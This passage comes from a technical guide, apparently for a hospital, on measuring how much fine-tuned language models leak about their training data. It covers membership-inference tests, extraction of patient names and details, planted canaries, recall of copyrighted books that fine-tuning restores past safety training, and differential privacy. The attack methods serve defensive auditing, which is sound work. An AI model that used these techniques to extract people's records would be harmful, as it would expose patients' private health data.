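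Other teams have found the same attack much weaker. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) ran Fu and colleagues' published code on models trained for three passes, and the attack identified 14% of members on average. Fewer passes are a likely reason for the drop, although neither study tested this directly.

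### Tests that look at individual tokens

The newest tests locate the evidence of membership within a text. Ilić and colleagues look only at error positions, the places where the fine-tuned model's most likely next token is wrong. During training, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is only 0.1 when p is 0.9, but 0.95 when p is 0.05. The evidence of training is therefore clearest at tokens the model predicts poorly, which it often still gets wrong afterwards.

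The test compares the log-probability of the correct token in the fine-tuned and base models at each error position. It adds up the increases (P) and the decreases (N), and the score is P/N. If four error positions have changes of +0.6, +0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, the score is 1.0/0.2 = 5. The test needs only one run through each model and no training.

The table gives the percentage of members each test found at a 1% false positive rate. The GPT-2 version here has 124 million parameters.

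| Model and training data | Loss threshold | Comparison with base | SPV-MIA | Error positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, encyclopaedia articles | 4.1 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, long news articles | 5.5 | 14.7 | 31.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA, encyclopaedia articles | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA, long news articles | 1.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
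| Llama 2 7B, LoRA, short news items | 1.6 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 46.7 |

Chen and colleagues reached a related conclusion. Fine-tuning improved predictions most on specialist terms, which appear in members and non-members alike. A few such terms can dominate a text's average and hide the evidence of membership. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, because these had worsened less in members. Their test therefore slides short windows along the text and calculates the share in which the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the base model. Each window counts equally, so a single extreme token cannot decide the result. Across eleven datasets, the test identified 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. Nobody has yet compared it with the error-position test on the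 same models.

Both tests need the probability of every token in the candidate text, which the hospital's interface does not return. But Chen and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for running language models, has an option that returns these values, so the hospital should check that this option is off.

### Training models with and without the record

The tests so far apply one threshold to every record. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, asks a separate question about each one: does the model's score for this record look more like the scores of models that trained on it, or of models that did not? The tester trains many models, some with the record and some without, and calculates

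Λ(x) = p(s | trained with x) / p(s | trained without x),

where s is the score of the model under test.

Suppose models trained without a certain note give it an average log-probability of about −2.5, and models trained with it give about −2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The hospital's model gives −2.25. If the scores follow normal distributions, this result is about 20 times as likely for a model that trained on the note as for one that didn't. The same score might not be evidence of training for a note that is easier to predict, so testing each record separately is more accurate.

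Ilić and colleagues call LiRA the gold standard for high-precision tests, but it can require hundreds of extra models. An outsider would also need notes like the hospital's to train them. The hospital already has the notes and can use the same models to test all of them. If it trains 20 LoRA adapters, each on a random half of the notes, every note will be in the training data of about ten adapters and missing from the rest. That gives only rough estimates.

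Some papers, including one by Fu and colleagues, also use the name LiRA for the simple comparison with a base model. A supplier that claims its model resisted LiRA may therefore mean this much weaker test.

### Why fine-tuning data are easier to detect

Early research on large language models gave a confusing picture of this risk because many tests concerned pre-training data. A base model is trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only once or a few times, so a single document has little effect on the weights. Ilić and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues that found membership tests on such models were often ineffective.

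Some other studies reported success, but their tests may have been detecting something other than membership. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia articles about events before a model's training cutoff as members and articles about later events as non-members. Maricato built a classifier that counts words and never queries the model, and it scored an AUC of 0.97 on WikiMIA. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier could tell old articles from new ones, which on this test set is the same as telling members from non-members. On another test set, which draws both groups from the same source, a test based on dates fell to 0.56.

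Fine-tuning removes most of the difficulty of telling whether a text was in the training data. The hospital has 10,000 notes instead of trillions of tokens, the model usually sees each note several times, and the attacker can often use the exact base model as a reference. To check that their results did not come from differences between the texts used in training and those left out, Chen and colleagues ran a word-counting classifier on the same data. It scored about 0.50, while their own test averaged 0.84.

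Chen and colleagues found that their test still beat the others when the reference model was not the target's true base, so hiding the base model's name would not help here either.

### Adaptation method, model size and number of passes

In *PrivAuditor*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Zhu, Chen and colleagues compared methods of adapting a model. They tested five families of language models on financial text, corporate climate policies and database queries. The table gives results for Llama 7B on the climate policies, using the comparison with a reference model.

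| Adaptation method | AUC of the membership test | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable vectors added to the input | 0.629 | 66.4% |
| Trainable vectors added at every layer | 0.648 | 67.1% |
| Small modules between layers | 0.675 | 66.9% |
| LoRA | 0.735 | 67.4% |
| Attention heads in the top two layers only | 0.788 | 66.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.882 | 67.7% |
| Examples placed in the prompt, no training | 0.922 | 53.4% |

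Full fine-tuning leaked far more than LoRA and was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate. The last row is much less certain than the others because those experiments had room for only ten samples and all seven attacks got exactly the same score. It still shows that data in a prompt are not automatically safe.

Ilić and colleagues found an even larger gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA with the newer error-position test. They trained three models on the long news articles with each method and measured the share of members the test identified at a 1% false positive rate.

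| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA protected the larger models less. Even at 7 billion parameters, the protection varied with the data, and the same test identified 46.7% of members in the short news items. Training time probably matters too, because Fu and colleagues identified 64.2% of members in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA for up to ten passes. A hospital that chooses LoRA to preserve refusals also gets some privacy, but training too long can remove much of it.

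The adapter's settings also matter. For the student research report *AI Safety*, Savine (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on descriptions of drug side effects. Memorisation rose with the adapter's rank and then levelled off. It also depended on which of the model's matrices had adapters. The risk generally seems to grow with the number of trained weights, but Du and colleagues describe a study in which training only a model's output layer leaked more than training the whole model.

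Zhu and colleagues tested versions of one model from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters and found that larger versions leaked more. Leakage also rose as they increased the number of passes over the training data from one to five, and fell when they trained on more data. Du and colleagues also report more leakage from larger models in an earlier study of clinical language models.

One pass over the fine-tuning data can cause a serious leak. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, they could identify 54.1% of members after the first pass and 90.2% after the third, again at a 1% false positive rate. All these figures assume that nobody has tampered with the base model, and a supplier who does so can raise them further.

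Repetitive data seem safer. Zhu and colleagues' attacks did worst on the database queries, many of which differed only in a name or a number. Discharge notes contain a lot of standard wording, but their details are too distinctive for the hospital to rely on this protection.

### Image generators

A membership test can also work without probabilities. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, 2023) studies Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text. The attacker has an image that may have been in the training data and can use the fine-tuned model only to generate images.

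The attacker gives the fine-tuned model the suspect image's caption, generates several images and measures how closely each resembles the original. If there is no caption, another model writes one. The attacker compares features that describe the images' content, because these work better than raw pixels. To learn how much resemblance indicates membership, the attacker fine-tunes a substitute model on a known set of similar images and trains a classifier on the results.

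The attack reached AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.93 on three datasets, one of them made up of faces. However, the standard experiment trained the model on only 100 images for 500 passes, which encourages memorisation. An image generator that a hospital fine-tuned on thousands of scans for a few passes would probably leak less.

Pang and Wang also tested the attack on seven models from a public website, each imitating a particular art style, and it achieved AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91. In this test the non-members were images unrelated to the training data, so the result shows that the attack can recognise a style a model has learned, but not that it can tell which of an artist's pictures were in the training data.

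Maricato tried to detect whether text was in a model's training data using only the model's sampled replies. When the member and non-member texts came from the same source, this did not significantly improve on a word-counting classifier. But these models had only been pre-trained, so the result does not show that the hospital's text-only interface is safe.

### A worked audit

Before training, the hospital sets aside some notes as non-members. It should split the notes by patient, because two notes about the same person share many details, and a held-out note could look like a member if another note about that patient was in the training data. It should also remove close copies.

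Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 member notes and 1,000 non-member notes. At the threshold it chooses, the test labels 120 of the members and 10 of the non-members as members. The true positive rate is 120/1,000, or 12%, and the false positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. The test labelled 130 notes as members in total, so its precision is 120/130, or 92%.

That 92% depends on half of the candidates being members. Now suppose an insurer has letters about 10,000 applicants, of whom 1 in 100 is in the training data. The test finds 12 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so its precision is 12/111, or about 11%. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members,

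precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

To compare models or training methods, the hospital should use the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, because this figure does not depend on who is on an attacker's list. The insurer cares about precision, and 11% may be too low to act on. But that is still 11 times the rate in the whole group, and an insurer that acted on it would also harm the 99 people it wrongly flagged.

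For an individual patient, the risk depends on what the attacker already suspects. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 12/1 = 12. An insurer that starts with odds of 1 to 99 would end up only about 11% sure that the patient was in the training data. A former spouse who thinks there is an even chance that the patient attended the clinic would end up 92% sure.

A stricter threshold can make an attack on a long list more precise. In Ilić and colleagues' LoRA experiment with Llama 2 on the long news articles, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% cut the share of members found from 17.6% to 4.3%. If 1 candidate in 100 were a member, precision would rise from about 15% to about 30%. The hospital can't measure a false positive rate of 0.1% with 1,000 non-members, because the estimate would depend on a single false alarm.

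The 1% false positive rate is itself uncertain. With 10 false alarms in 1,000 non-members, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the insurer's precision could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of non-members and measure the false positive rate on another, since a threshold fitted to one set may do worse on new notes.

### How audits mislead

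An average can hide people who are badly exposed. According to Maricato, Knolle and colleagues found medical classifiers whose AUC was close to chance even though some records were highly vulnerable, and the share of vulnerable records grew with model size. The patients most at risk may be those with rare diseases or unusual histories. The hospital should therefore look at which notes the test found as well as how many. Chance alone would flag about 10 of the 1,000 members, so one positive result does not prove a note is exposed. A note that stands out in the likelihood-ratio test, which compares many training runs, is a better candidate for removal.

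The choice of non-members can make an audit overestimate or underestimate leakage. If the members are notes from 2025 and the non-members are from 2026, an attack could tell them apart by a new drug or a redesigned form, and the audit would report leakage that isn't there. If some of the non-members are near-copies of training notes, the audit will underestimate the leakage. A word-counting classifier like Maricato's can check for the first problem with little compute. If it can tell the two groups apart without using the model, the hospital should choose new non-members.

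Note length can also cause errors. In an experiment with texts of different lengths, Ilić and colleagues found that their test tended to miss long members and flag short non-members. The wrongly flagged texts averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Discharge notes vary widely in length, so the hospital should set separate thresholds for short and long notes.

A weak attack can make a leaky model look safe. In the GPT-2 model trained on encyclopaedia articles, a loss threshold alone found 4.1% of members, while the error-position test found 66.3%. The true risk may be higher still. A hospital that passed an audit in 2024 should repeat it with the tests published since then, even if it has not changed the model.

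## Measuring how much training text and personal data can be extracted

A membership test checks a text that the attacker already has. In data extraction, the attacker starts with less, perhaps a patient's name or the first lines of a letter, and tries to make the model supply the rest. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so the hospital has to measure extraction separately. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites work by Hayes and colleagues in which a record's vulnerability to membership tests did not directly predict whether an attacker could extract it.

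### Memorised text, recovered details and guesses

Suppose a training note says that Anna Berg, 54, came in on 3 March for a hip replacement and went home on rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. If the model is given the first few words of the note and reproduces the rest exactly, it has memorised the text verbatim. If someone asks which drug Anna Berg takes, using different wording from the note, and the model answers rivaroxaban, it may have learned the link between her name and the drug, which would be recovery of a personal detail from its context.

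Doctors often prescribe rivaroxaban after a hip replacement, so a model that has never seen a patient's note might still guess correctly that she was prescribed it. Such a guess leaks nothing from her record, but an auditor who only checks the model's output against the data will count it as a leak. An extraction test therefore needs a way to estimate how many correct answers are guesses.

### The standard audit

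The auditor gives the fine-tuned model the beginning of each note in a sample of its training data and lets it continue. A program then searches the continuation for long runs of tokens that exactly match the rest of the note. The usual minimum is 30 or 50 tokens, since a run that long rarely matches by accident. The auditor repeats the test on the base model and subtracts that result from the fine-tuned model's.

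In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much text could be extracted from models trained on real patient records. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA to list likely diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results, using 10,000 records of people admitted through the emergency department of the Yale New Haven Health System. The table gives the percentage of training records for which each model reproduced a run of matching text.

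| Tokens of the record in the prompt | 30-token run, untuned | 30-token run, fine-tuned | 50-token run, untuned | 50-token run, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3.89 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 17.26 | 0.13 | 1.66 |
| 300 | 4.17 | 23.82 | 0.77 | 4.79 |
| 500 | 7.24 | 28.17 | 1.63 | 5.47 |

With 500 tokens in the prompt, even the untuned model produced a 30-token match for 7.24% of the records. Some of these matches are probably standard phrases, or text that a record repeats from its opening. Subtracting the untuned model's rate leaves an increase of about 21 percentage points from fine-tuning. The 50-token prompt is closer to what an outsider with a few lines of a letter could use. At the 2.29% rate for that prompt length, the attack would work on about 230 of the hospital's 10,000 notes.

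Some correct guesses remain after subtracting the base model's result, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the hospital's forms and the names of its doctors. The model could therefore reproduce a standard closing paragraph from a note it has never seen. To account for this, the hospital should run the same test on held-out notes from other patients. Suppose the fine-tuned model matches 6% of training notes and 4% of held-out notes, while the base model matches 1% of both. Of the five-percentage-point difference between the models on training notes, about two points come from memorising particular notes and the other three from learning the hospital's usual wording.

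As in the refusal tests, a single attempt can miss an answer the model gives only occasionally. The hospital has the weights, so it can calculate the probability of the correct continuation directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Searching for long runs of copied text misses short details. Li and colleagues removed one of the four answer options from medical exam questions and asked models to supply it. Med-Llama-3 8B, a medical model fine-tuned on these questions, gave the exact missing option for 18.1% of one set but reproduced a 30-token run for only 0.19%. An ordinary Llama 3 chat model also gave the missing option for 14.2%, and the original LLaMA, whose public fine-tuning data do not include these questions, did so for 6.0%. Llama 3 may already have been trained on the questions, in which case subtracting its score from the medical model's would hide some of the memorisation.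 This problem is less likely to arise with private discharge notes.

### Planted codes and exposure

The hospital can avoid most of the guessing problem by planting random codes in its training data. For example, it can invent a patient, write a note about her and include a random six-digit locker code. After training, it gives the model the text before the code, calculates the probability of each of the million possible codes and ranks them. Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2019, called exposure:

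exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted code).

A code that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits, and one that ranks 1,000th has about 10 bits. A random code that the model never saw is equally likely to have any rank, so it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 bits.

If scoring a million codes takes too long, the hospital can compare the planted code with a random sample. When none of 10,000 random codes scores higher, the planted code is probably among the top 300 of the million, which means an exposure of at least 11.7 bits.

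A code can have high exposure and still be unlikely to appear in the model's output, because even the top-ranked code may have a probability of only 1%. Exposure can therefore detect memorisation before ordinary prompts do, which makes it useful for comparing training methods. It is less useful for estimating how many real patients are at risk, because names and diagnoses are not random digits.

### Counting personal details in the outputs

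Li and colleagues also searched 10,000 outputs of their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for protected health information, the US legal term for health details that can identify someone. They had deliberately left such details in the training records. An automatic tool flagged possible instances, which the researchers checked against the original records. They confirmed 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations, a total of 3,192.

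The 32% figure counts details, and one output can contain several, so the share of outputs that leaked something could be lower. If each leaking output had four details, for instance, about 800 outputs would account for the total. The details also vary in how much they reveal. An age alone identifies almost nobody, and some of the names may belong to doctors, since the example in the study is a doctor's signature on a report. The main results include no count for the untuned model, so it is unclear how many of the ages and dates were guesses.

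The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 128 sensitive items that the tool had missed. Thirty were identifiers, though 23 of these gave only the patient's sex. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition and included 19 mentions of substance use or similar histories. Because they chose outputs with high overlap, these counts cannot be scaled up to all 10,000 outputs.

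### Details that appear only in the inputs

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model memorises a patient's name when the name appears in the request it reads during training but not in the response it learns to write. Their largest medical dataset contained 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich. They fine-tuned models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary.

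Each model was tested for memorisation by giving it the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training data and checking whether it continued with that name. An easier version of the test also supplied the name's first letter. The table shows how many times each model gave the correct name when the most likely token was chosen at each step.

| Model | No letter, untuned | No letter, fine-tuned | First letter, untuned | First letter, fine-tuned |
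|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |

The fine-tuned Gemma 12B produced 40 correct names, but the untuned model produced 51, so the count of 40 does not by itself show a serious leak from fine-tuning. With the first letter supplied, fine-tuning increased the count in all four models below 4 billion parameters and reduced it in the three larger ones. One model's increase to 91 was unusually large, as its average over several training runs was about 46.

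Sampling 32 random continuations per prompt raised the fine-tuned Llama 1B's count from 1 to 71, but the untuned model's count was 82. The researchers also counted any name from the dataset, whether or not it belonged in that place. By this measure, Llama 8B produced 1,781 names before fine-tuning and 5,469 after. But the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310, so the fine-tuned model was mostly repeating a small set.

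These results suggest that names in the inputs leaked only a little, but they do not show that the inputs are safe, because fine-tuning made the 1B model assign higher probabilities to the correct names. Szep and colleagues found that more elaborate prompts could extract more, and they treat their main test as an approximate lower bound.

### Reconstructing details about a named person

Many attackers would know a patient's name but not the training text around it. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied this case in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They took real questions from online medical and legal forums and added conversations in which invented people asked for help with tasks such as writing to a doctor. They put the invented personal details in the responses, so the model trained on these details directly.

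The researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on each dataset. They then tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth, using either the name alone or the complete training record with the personal details removed. The table gives the percentage of details in the medical data that appeared among the attacker's 50 best guesses.

| Detail | Name only, untuned | Name only, fine-tuned | Redacted record, untuned | Redacted record, fine-tuned |
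|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Email address | 7.9 | 15.9 | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Date of birth | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The untuned model could guess some email addresses because people often base them on their names. It also suggested New York and Los Angeles for almost every prompt, so the researchers left those cities out. Dates of birth are much harder to guess. Fifty random dates from a 60-year period would include the right one about 0.2% of the time, so the name-only result for dates is no better than chance.

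The redacted record made the attack considerably more successful for all three details. As with PreCurious, publishing de-identified notes could therefore help an attacker.

The search method matters as well. A standard search builds up an answer token by token and keeps only the likeliest partial answers. It may discard a date beginning "12/3" in favour of "12/1", even if "12/31" would have been the likeliest complete date. Furukawa and Oprea's method keeps more partial answers and then, for cities and dates of birth, scores the best complete ones by

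log p(answer | prompt about the person) − log p(answer | general prompt).

Suppose Chicago scores −2.0 with the person's name in the prompt and −1.5 without it, while Toledo scores −3.5 and −6.0. The new method ranks cities by the difference, which is −0.5 for Chicago and 2.5 for Toledo, so Toledo comes first. Chicago is more likely overall, but adding the name makes only Toledo more likely. Given only the name, the new method found 15.7% of cities, compared with 8.6% for the best standard search. An audit that uses a standard search could therefore miss much of the leakage.

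Another way to remove guesses is to subtract the base model's log-probability for the same answer, as some membership tests do. Furukawa and Oprea describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues (not the team that used the Yale records) that used such differences to reconstruct whole instruction-response pairs. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have the exact base model. This is reasonable for many proprietary models, but the hospital's base model is public.

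Both comparisons need token probabilities, which the hospital's text-only interface does not return, though some hosted services do. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's service, which gave them the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. Given only a name, they found 13.2% of email addresses in 50 guesses, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

### What membership tests add

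An attacker does not know whether the model's reply is correct. Membership tests could help the attacker pick the best of several candidate continuations, or check the one already picked. Al Sahili and colleagues tested both uses on GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older model with public pre-training data. They generated 20 continuations for each of 1,000 passages that appeared exactly once in those data.

Membership tests barely helped to pick the right continuation. The model's most probable continuation was exactly right for 50.8% of the passages, and the best membership test raised this to 51.0%.

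Checking the chosen continuations worked better. The best test measures how much more likely a continuation becomes when the model is given the true opening. It had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the plain probability. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 continuations, half of them correct, and sets a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The best test keeps about 205 correct and 25 wrong, so 89% of what remains is correct. The plain probability keeps about 186 correct and 25 wrong, so 88% is correct. An attacker can therefore filter out most wrong answers without a sophisticated test, but also loses many correct ones.

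The hospital can check answers against its own records, so an audit does not need this step. But the hospital should not assume that a model's many false answers will hide the true ones.

### What raises leakage

**Repetition.** Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on Enron company emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number they wanted to extract. They repeated some of these emails in the training data, then prompted each model with the text before each number. The table shows the percentage of numbers each model completed correctly.

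| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5 | 37.6 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

These rates may overstate how much can be extracted from models fine-tuned on private data. The Enron emails have been public for years, and Furukawa and Oprea warn that fine-tuning on such collections may only strengthen what a model memorised in pre-training. The main results don't include figures for the untuned models, which would show whether they had already memorised the emails.

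Szep and colleagues found a much weaker effect. How often a name occurred in the German summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, and the models memorised those only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. The two results may differ because the Enron experiment repeated the same email, so the same words always came before the number, whereas a name in the summaries can appear in many contexts. Removing duplicate notes is still sensible, but a name that appears only once is not necessarily safe from extraction.

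More passes through the training data increase memorisation, which can start well before a model overfits. Li and colleagues followed Med-Llama-3 8B through ten passes over the Yale records. Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The share of records with a 30-token match was 7.5% after the seventh pass and 11.6% after the tenth. Stopping when accuracy peaked would therefore have prevented some of the leakage, but much of it had already happened by then.

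Larger models memorise more of their pre-training data. Al Sahili and colleagues extracted 19.8% of their test passages from a model with 125 million parameters and 70.6% from one with 6 billion. The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning increases extraction more in larger models. When Furukawa and Oprea allowed five guesses per email address, fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 0.6 percentage points for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points for one with 7 billion and 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. In the German study, the larger models gave more correct names before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning increased the count mainly in the smaller ones.

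**Details in inputs or responses.** The findings may disagree because the personal details were in different places. Furukawa and Oprea put them in the responses, which the model learns to reproduce, and found clear leakage. Szep and colleagues looked for names in the inputs and found little beyond what the untuned models could guess. But the two studies also used different data, models and attacks. The hospital can compare the two placements more cleanly by planting some random codes in its training requests and others in the responses, then measuring their exposure.

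### Recall of pre-training text after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text that it memorised before fine-tuning. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, demonstrated this with 81 copyrighted books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages in an author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and generated 100 passages from each summary.

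The researchers measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within runs of at least five words reproduced in any generated passage, excluding wording the model could have copied from the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest match was 26 words. Average coverage across the three models was 35.2% after fine-tuning on other books by the same author, and 48.5% when the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on other authors' books. The comparison with the starting figure is approximate because that figure covers only GPT-4o.

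Coverage also overstates how complete the copying would look to a reader. It combines 100 attempts at each passage, and in the Murakami experiment about 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Some copying is still unmistakable, such as GPT-4o's reproduction of 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

To find out what caused the recall, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models reproduced about as much of the book as they did after training on Murakami, but very little after training on machine-written stories. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning a model on text from its pre-training data restores its ability to reproduce other text it memorised.

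The clearest evidence about safety training comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the pre-trained model and the chat version. Coverage of the books was as high as 92.0% in the pre-trained model and between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chat version. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Chat and safety training had therefore made the model much less likely to recite the books without removing the text from its weights.

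According to Liu and colleagues, AI companies have cited safety training and output filters in court as protection against copying. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that safety-trained models rarely copy long passages when used as released. That protection can fail once a customer fine-tunes the model, even through the developer's own service, as happened with GPT-4o and Gemini. A filter outside the model's weights can still help, and Gemini's filter blocked some of the copied passages and returned an empty reply.

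The hospital's concern is personal data in the base model, especially if it chooses a model that already has medical training. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA 13B, which was trained on de-identified hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, it reproduced a 30-token run 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. Further fine-tuning may not remove such text. In Meditron 7B, another medical model, most of the memorised passages remained after fine-tuning on exam questions.

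The hospital should therefore test whether the model reproduces text from the base model's training data, using whatever part of that data it can obtain, as well as text from its own notes. It should repeat the test on the base model's data after the trial fine-tune, because a chat model that reproduces none of this text when downloaded may reproduce some after fine-tuning.

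## Training with differential privacy and other limits on leakage

Leakage tests cover only the attacks that the hospital tries. Differential privacy limits what any attack on the trained model can reveal about one record. The training software enforces this limit by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate, and the protection is narrower than the name implies.

### The guarantee

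Training involves chance, so two runs on the same notes produce different weights. Differential privacy compares the models that training might produce from a dataset D with those it might produce from D′, which is the same dataset without one record. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set S of possible results.

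S can be any set of models an attacker might look for, such as all those that output the name of the drug Anna Berg takes. Suppose the drug is easy to guess, so 10% of training runs without her note would produce such a model. With her note, the share can rise to at most 27% when ε is 1, or 11% when ε is 0.1, plus δ in each case. The guarantee holds for every S, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or prior knowledge.

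The number δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ and otherwise ignored the data would satisfy the definition even with ε at 0, so δ has to be very small. Liu and colleagues, who developed PreCurious, follow the common rule of setting δ to n^−1.1 for n records. For 10,000 notes, that gives 0.00004, and such an algorithm would publish 0.4 notes on average. Private training does not fail in this way, but a δ of one in a million would be a safer choice for the hospital.

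The inequality also limits membership inference. Let S be all the models for which an attacker's test labels a certain note as a member. The left side is then the test's true positive rate (TPR) for that note, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the inequality to the models that the test does not flag gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε. The table shows the lower of the two limits at a false positive rate of 1%, with δ set to 0.

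| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The inequality allows almost perfect detection when ε is 8. When ε is 1, a positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 2.7, so a former spouse who thinks there is an even chance that a patient attended the clinic could become at most 73% sure.

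### How private training works

The standard method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Feng and Tramèr describe its steps, which the software repeats throughout training:

1. Pick a random batch, including each note with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each note. If its length is greater than a limit C, shorten it to C.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
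4. Divide by the expected batch size and use the result to update the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, C is 1, and a batch contains two notes with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so the software shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. They add up to (0.9, 1.2). Adding noise of (0.5, −0.7) gives (1.4, 0.5), and dividing by the number of notes gives (0.7, 0.25). The shortening, usually called clipping, ensures that no note can change the total by more than 1, however unusual the note is. The noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

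Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and the software tracks the total to calculate the final ε. Choosing notes at random for each step lowers ε, because a step reveals nothing about the notes it leaves out. More passes through the data raise ε. With the noise level fixed, Feng and Tramèr reached an ε of 1 after 3 passes, 3 after 27, 5 after 69 and 8 after 156.

In this example, the noise is more than half as large as the useful signal. A batch of 1,000 notes would receive the same total noise, so the average would be much more accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) therefore describes large batches and large datasets as general requirements for private fine-tuning. The hospital could use batches of 1,000, but each batch would contain a tenth of the hospital's notes, so choosing notes at random would protect each one less.

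### Protecting patients rather than notes

The guarantee above covers one record, and software normally treats each training example as a record. A patient with ten notes has ten records. To compare the dataset with and without this patient, one has to apply the inequality ten times, so an ε of 1 per note becomes 10 for the patient. The odds can then change by a factor of about 22,000. The allowance δ grows as well, by a factor of

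1 + e + e² + … + e⁹ ≈ 12,800.

A δ of 0.00004 per note would become about 0.5, which is no protection at all.

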